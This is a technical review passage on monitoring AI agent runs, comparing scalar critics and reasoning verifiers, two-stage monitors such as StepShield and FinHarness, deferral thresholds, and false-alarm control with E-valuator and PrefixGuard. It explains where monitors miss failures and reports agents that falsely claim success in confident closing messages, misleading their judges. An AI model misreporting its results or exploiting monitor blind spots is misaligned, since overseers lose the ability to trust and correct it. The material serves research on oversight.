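| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double at 256× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

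Majority voting did better at small compute budgets in every case. It stops improving when additional solutions no longer change the most common answer, which for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH happened at about 128 solutions. Beyond that point, only the verifier can benefit from extra compute, because it can pick out a correct answer that few solutions reach. Its advantage was greatest on hard problems.

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing budget $C$ between writing solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of checks per solution grew as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

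Montgomery and colleagues added a scalar verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to the comparison. The reasoning verifier, Heimdall, had 32 billion. A 32B model wrote solutions to AIME 2025 problems, and the table shows the average cost of writing and checking 32 solutions to one problem.

| Task | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Write 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Score each once with the scalar verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 seconds |
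| Check each twice with the reasoning verifier | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

Picking the solution that the scalar verifier scored highest out of 32 gave an accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Combining the verifier's scores with voting worked better. One method adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. It reached 68.8%. Another averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions support it. It reached 69.1%, which is 2.5 percentage points above majority voting, equivalent to less than one of the 30 problems.

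Heimdall, a reasoning verifier, also used the penalty for rare answers. At its most efficient setting, two checks per solution, it did worse than the scalar combinations at budgets below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations or 22.5 minutes per problem, and better at larger budgets.

Montgomery and colleagues emphasise that the scalar combination leads the reasoning verifier by 15.3 percentage points at 13.8 minutes. According to their timings, the reasoning verifier has just enough time to write one solution and check it twice, so it has no other solutions to choose from. With two more minutes, it can handle four solutions, and the lead shrinks to 2.8 points.

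Checking each solution once takes about 76 times as many operations with Heimdall as with the scalar verifier, partly because Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters. With models of equal size, the ratio would probably be closer to four.

These budgets don't apply to agents. Majority voting works when many solutions end in the same number, but two correct patches for the same issue may share hardly any code. Deferral also involves only one run, which rules out voting, so the alternatives to a better judge are more frequent checks or more of a person's time.

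### Calling the verifier only for doubtful steps

A two-stage arrangement combines a cheap score with a reasoning verifier. The cheap score, from a probe or small critic, runs at every step, and the system calls the verifier only when that score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. If the cheap score costs $c_1$ per step, the verifier costs $c_2$ and the system calls it on a fraction $\alpha$ of steps, the average cost per step is

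$$c = c_1 + \alpha c_2.$$

In the 50-step run, calling the verifier on 10% of steps means five calls. With ten analyses per call, it writes 40,000 tokens instead of 400,000, and the waiting time also falls by about 90%.

The reading cost falls less, because a verifier called late in the run still has to read everything up to that point. If the five calls come at steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, reading costs $0.48 at the Opus prices if the cache lasts between calls, and $0.99 if it doesn't. The verifier then costs $1.58 or $2.09 in total, compared with $12.22 for ten analyses at every step.

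*StepShield* (2026) reports such savings for a system that detects rogue behaviour by agents rather than task failure. Its first stage uses fixed text patterns, which cost almost nothing to run, and settles 74.2% of steps. The other 25.8%, with confidence between 0.40 and 0.80, go to a language model at $0.0003 each. This lowers the cost of 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08. The saving follows directly from the share of steps settled early and doesn't show how many of those verdicts were right.

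A system can also use several steps together to decide whether to call the stronger judge. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for agents in finance, adds up the risk scores of the most recent steps. If the sum exceeds a threshold, a stronger model judges the next step; otherwise a cheaper one does. With a hypothetical threshold of 1.0 over three steps, scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 would bring in the stronger model, although no single score is alarming. Both models see at most two earlier steps, which limits how much they read but may leave out evidence from the rest of the run.

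Two-stage systems have worked well in safety monitoring. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses probes as a first filter before language-model monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work on detecting misuse in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using close to the same compute as the probe alone. Neither result is about whether an agent will complete its task.

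When a score is doubtful because the record lacks the decisive evidence, the verifier's judgment may be just as uncertain, so calling it may be a waste. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) trains a second probe to predict how much the expert model's score would improve on the first probe's. On four safety datasets, using this prediction to choose when to call the expert model worked better across much of the budget range than using the first probe's uncertainty.

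The main weakness is that the verifier never checks failures that the low-compute score confidently rates as safe. Suppose 70% of failed runs reach the verifier at some point, and it catches 90% of those. The system then catches 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of failures, and even a perfect verifier would catch only 70%. In the calendar example, a low-compute score that relies on test results would be high just before the submission, so the system wouldn't call a verifier that could have tried the missing subtraction.

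Widening the range of scores that count as doubtful catches more of these failures but requires more verifier calls. An operator can also send a few randomly chosen steps to the verifier, regardless of the critic's score. In the 50-step run, the verifier writes 8,000 more tokens for each such step. These random checks would catch only a few of the missed failures, but over many runs they would show how often the verifier's verdict differs from a critic score outside the doubtful range. They would not reveal failures that both judges miss, for example because both rely on the agent's claim that its fix works.

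## Predicting failure during a run and deciding when to defer

Scoring a run at every step is worthwhile only if the scores improve the decision about when to call in a person. That decision depends on how burdensome a request for help is, how harmful an unnoticed failure would be, and how likely the agent is to succeed alone.

### The deferral threshold

Let $p$ be the chance that the run succeeds if the agent continues alone, $c$ the cost of asking a person, and $L$ the loss from an undetected failure. Assume that the person always prevents the failure. Continuing then costs $(1-p)L$ on average and asking costs $c$, so asking is cheaper when

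$$(1-p)L > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $L = 10$, the threshold is 0.9. If a judge gives a score of 0.95 to runs whose true chance of success is 0.7, the system lets them continue at an expected loss of 3 each, when asking would have meant a loss of 1. Over 100 such runs, the error adds 200 to the expected loss. The opposite error does less harm. If a run with a true chance of 0.95 gets a score of 0.7, the system asks, accepting a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. A score of 0.99 for a run with a true chance of 0.92 adds no loss, since both values are above the threshold.

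If the person can rescue only a fraction $r$ of failing runs, the threshold becomes $1 - c/(rL)$. With $r = 0.5$, it falls to 0.8. Late alarms are less useful because there may be little left to rescue, for example after the agent has deleted the wrong files.

The formula compares asking now with never asking, but during a run the system can also wait. Suppose the agent is about to run some tests and the chance of success, $p$, is 0.85. By the formula, the system should ask now, at a cost of 1. But the tests will pass with probability 0.8. Passing would raise $p$ to 0.98, and failing would lower it to 0.33. Waiting for the result and asking only if the tests fail costs 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 on average, plus the cost of running the tests. Waiting is much less attractive before a step that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

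### An agent that predicts its own outcome

Hathidara trained the agent itself to estimate $p$. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (simulated shopping). At each step, it wrote an action and then its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. It wrote no reasoning. Training rewarded confidence that matched the final outcome, by default with a Brier reward.

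The first experiment used recorded runs, one per task. After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step. The table gives the AUROC over all steps, and its last column uses only the part of the trained confidence that a regression on step number and output length could not predict.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
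|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Step number is such a strong predictor because a successful run stops when the task is done, while a failing one often continues to the step limit. Suppose every successful run takes 10 steps and every failed run takes 30. A score that falls by one at each step would have an AUROC of 0.83, because two thirds of the steps in failed runs come after step 10. But at step 5 every run has the same score, so the score can't help anyone decide which runs to interrupt.

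Training improved prediction beyond this effect, since the untrained agent's adjusted verbal confidence was close to chance in all three environments. A simpler signal, the untrained agent's average certainty about the tokens it wrote, adjusted in the same way, beat the trained agent's verbal confidence on ALFWorld (AUROC 0.707), matched it on WebShop (0.810) and did worse on TextWorld (0.586).

Hathidara also trained the agent with PPO, which uses a scalar critic. The AUROC stayed at 0.500 because the agent never learned to state its confidence in a readable format. The critic started untrained and gave noisy signals during the first updates. The experiment didn't use the critic's own estimates to predict failure, so it doesn't show how well scalar critics work as monitors.

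### Separating hard tasks from failing attempts

In a second experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward, while its success rate hardly changed. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Its Brier score over all steps was 0.044 to 0.054, about the same as a constant forecast of the base rate would score. Over the first three steps, where about 20% of steps belonged to successful runs, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.15 to 0.16 of a constant forecast.

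Live training involved several attempts at each task, so Hathidara could compare attempts at the same task, which was not possible with the recorded runs. The table gives the AUROC for each comparison on ALFWorld, with the range across the four rewards.

| Steps compared | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Any tasks, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Average confidence per task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
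| Same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The gain in the first row doesn't carry over to the last two, where none of the changes was distinguishable from zero on tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training. Before training, the agent could only weakly tell its good attempts from its bad ones, and training didn't measurably improve this. It did learn to recognise hard tasks sooner. At its first step, before any feedback from the environment, its AUROC across tasks rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

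On TextWorld, the within-task AUROC on shared tasks rose after training by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three. The trained agent was still close to guessing, with an average of 0.506 over those three steps, compared with 0.476 before training. Hathidara could not establish whether the reward for accurate confidence caused the gain, because a control agent rewarded only for the correct format reached 0.517.

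Knowing that a task is hard is still useful for deferral, because it lowers $p$. But an operator can use that information to give the task to a person before the agent starts, so scoring every step is worthwhile only if it reveals something about the current attempt.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found the same problem on a larger scale, mostly with coding agents. In their example, an agent attempted two Django issues ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns each issue its failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 runs, but an AUROC of 0.500 within each issue.

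With thousands of tasks, nearly every pair of a successful and a failed run comes from different tasks or agents. On 80,036 SWE-agent runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate of the agent's other attempts at the same task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. The table shows the results on the same runs for classifiers that read the start of each run.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
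|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, so the first and last rows cover different mixes of runs. In another collection, with 67,074 runs by a stronger agent on the OpenHands platform, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20.

The current run also added little once the task's history was known. On LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains, a predictor based on the outcomes of the agent's other attempts at the same task had a Brier score of 0.103. Adding features from the full current run left the score at 0.103, and those features alone gave 0.211. This history doesn't exist for a task the agent has never tried.

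Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also simulated stopping weak runs at turn 5 and using the saved tokens for other attempts. Solving more tasks this way required a monitor with a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. Deferring to a person may require less accuracy, because the person can let a healthy run continue, while a stopped run is lost. Even so, the results give little reason to expect reliable warnings in the first few turns of a coding run.

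### How repeated checks add up

A fixed threshold causes another problem when a system checks it at every step. Suppose that at any given step, a run that will eventually succeed has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold. If these dips are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a run of $T$ steps is

$$1 - 0.95^T.$$

If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful run is 64% over 20 steps and 92% over 50. Keeping that chance to 10% over 50 steps would require a false alarm rate of only 0.2% per step. Real scores at neighbouring steps tend to rise and fall together, which makes the total lower than under independence, but it can still be far above 5%.

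A perfectly calibrated judge can still raise false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores 99% of runs at 0.005 and the other 1% at 0.5, with both scores equal to the true chance of success. A system that flags every run scoring below 0.01 would flag about half of all successful runs, because the large low-scoring group contains almost as many successes as the small high-scoring one.

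Limiting false alarms is also a different goal from minimising expected loss. With the threshold of 0.9, the system should ask about a run with an 80% chance of success, even though four in five such requests will be false alarms. A limit on false alarms makes more sense when reviewers can handle only so many requests or when interruptions do damage. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which a critic that predicted failure well offline still lowered an agent's success rate by disrupting runs that were going well.

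### E-valuator

The method that Sadhuka and colleagues call E-valuator turns the scores of any judge into an alarm with a limited false-alarm rate over the whole run. It treats the scores so far, $S_1, \ldots, S_t$, as evidence and asks how much more likely that sequence is in a failed run than in a successful one:

$$M_t = \frac{P(S_1, \ldots, S_t \mid Y = 0)}{P(S_1, \ldots, S_t \mid Y = 1)}.$$

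For continuous scores, the probabilities are densities. The system raises an alarm the first time $M_t$ exceeds a threshold.

Estimating the two distributions directly would be difficult, so E-valuator uses Bayes' rule. For each step number $t$, it trains a classifier, by default logistic regression, to estimate the chance of success $g_t$ from the scores so far. If $b$ is the overall success rate, then

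$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \times \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

When the success rate is 0.6, a run that still looks average has $g_t = 0.6$ and $M_t = 1$. If the scores lower $g_t$ to 0.2, $M_t$ rises to 4 × 1.5 = 6.

If the ratio were exact, setting the threshold would require no further data. Among successful runs, $M_t$ would average 1 at every step and never fall below 0, so at any one step it could reach 10 in at most a tenth of them. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the whole run. However long a successful run lasts, the chance that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

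In practice the ratio is only an estimate, so E-valuator sets the threshold from a second group of labelled runs. It uses the highest $M_t$ from each successful run, so the threshold already accounts for repeated checks. With 100 successful runs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, leaving ten of these maxima above the threshold would match the target in the sample, but the true rate could be higher. E-valuator therefore leaves only four above it if the user wants 95% confidence that the true rate is within the target.

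Formally, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of labelled runs, the system will flag at most a fraction $\alpha$ of future successful runs. This guarantee requires at least $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ labelled successes, which is 29 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the system never flags a run.

The guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate or the ratio is poorly estimated, although improving either helps to catch more failures. It assumes that the successful runs used to set the threshold and those in later use are independent draws from the same distribution. A change in the agent's success rate alone would not break the guarantee, because it concerns only successful runs. A new agent, a new version of the judge or a different kind of task could break it by changing the scores that successful runs receive.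 The limit is also an average over all tasks, so the false-alarm rate on hard tasks may be much higher than $\alpha$.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and question answering, not on coding or web agents. The table shows results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%. Power is the share of failed runs that the method flags.

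| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Ratio with a randomised version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a threshold from labelled runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within the 40% target and caught more than twice as many failures as the only other method that did. It ended failed runs after 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for that method. But that target is very permissive for deferral, and interrupting 31% of successful runs would be unacceptable in many settings. On MATH, stopping flagged runs reduced token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

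Many of the alarms on MATH came after the first step. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's first action is important. The judge may also have been detecting hard problems, because its input after one step is little more than the problem itself. Run length can contribute too, since the classifier for step $t$ is trained only on runs that reached step $t$.

On three datasets, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote a probability after each tool call, without any reasoning. On the other three, a pretrained reward model computed a probability for each reasoning step without generating text. The two judges never scored the same dataset, so the results do not show which kind gives earlier warnings.

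### How early each kind detects failure

A limited search found no experiment that compares how early a trained scalar critic and a reasoning verifier detect failure at the same false-alarm rate. The closest work, *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), builds a small scalar monitor and compares it with a prompted language model on prefixes of agent runs.

PrefixGuard feeds the word frequencies of each step into a small recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size summary of the run and outputs a risk of failure. It needs no language model during the run. Huang and colleagues trained it on outcomes from four benchmarks and set its threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. Averaged over different warning horizons, it flagged between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

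Whether such a monitor pays depends on the missed failures. Suppose 80% of runs succeed, $c = 1$ and $L = 10$. Never asking costs 2 per run and asking about every run costs 1. A monitor with a false-alarm rate $f$ that catches a share $r$ of failures costs

$$c\,(0.8f + 0.2r) + 0.2\,(1-r)\,L,$$

if every alarm comes early enough for the person to help. With $f = 0.1$, catching 93% of failures lowers the cost to 0.41 per run. Catching 56.1% gives 1.07, slightly more than asking about every run.

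The language-model judge in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had no training for the task. It scored a sample of 200 prefixes for the risk of failure within the next three steps. Huang and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold drops and the monitor catches more failing prefixes. The judge scored 0.450 on WebArena, 0.396 on τ²-Bench, 0.080 on SkillsBench and 0.107 on TerminalBench, no better than a simple anomaly detector and far below PrefixGuard.

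This is evidence against using an untrained language model as an alarm at every step, but it doesn't settle the choice between scalar and generative judges. PrefixGuard was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmarks, so it had learned how long failing runs usually last, which helps it predict a failure within three steps. Huang and colleagues have not measured its performance on unseen tasks or agents. The measure is also based on rankings of individual prefixes, so it doesn't show how early each judge would have raised its first alarm.

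*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also compares the two kinds, testing how well they detect false successes, which are finished runs where the agent claims success but the state of the environment shows that it failed. On τ²-Bench, five language-model judges had an AUROC of at most 0.65 with any of the prompts tested, while a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. With the same number of human reviews, such classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The judges seemed to rely on the agent's confident closing message. As with PrefixGuard, only the classifiers had learned from labelled runs.

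A reasoning verifier can also point to a specific mistake, but that step may be a poor place to call in a person, because the agent's chance of success often does not fall there. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed intermediate states from 107 failed coding runs and restarted the agent from them to estimate its chance of success at each point. Four leading language models also marked where each run went wrong. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Restarting from the point the measurements favoured raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting from a step marked by a language model lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.
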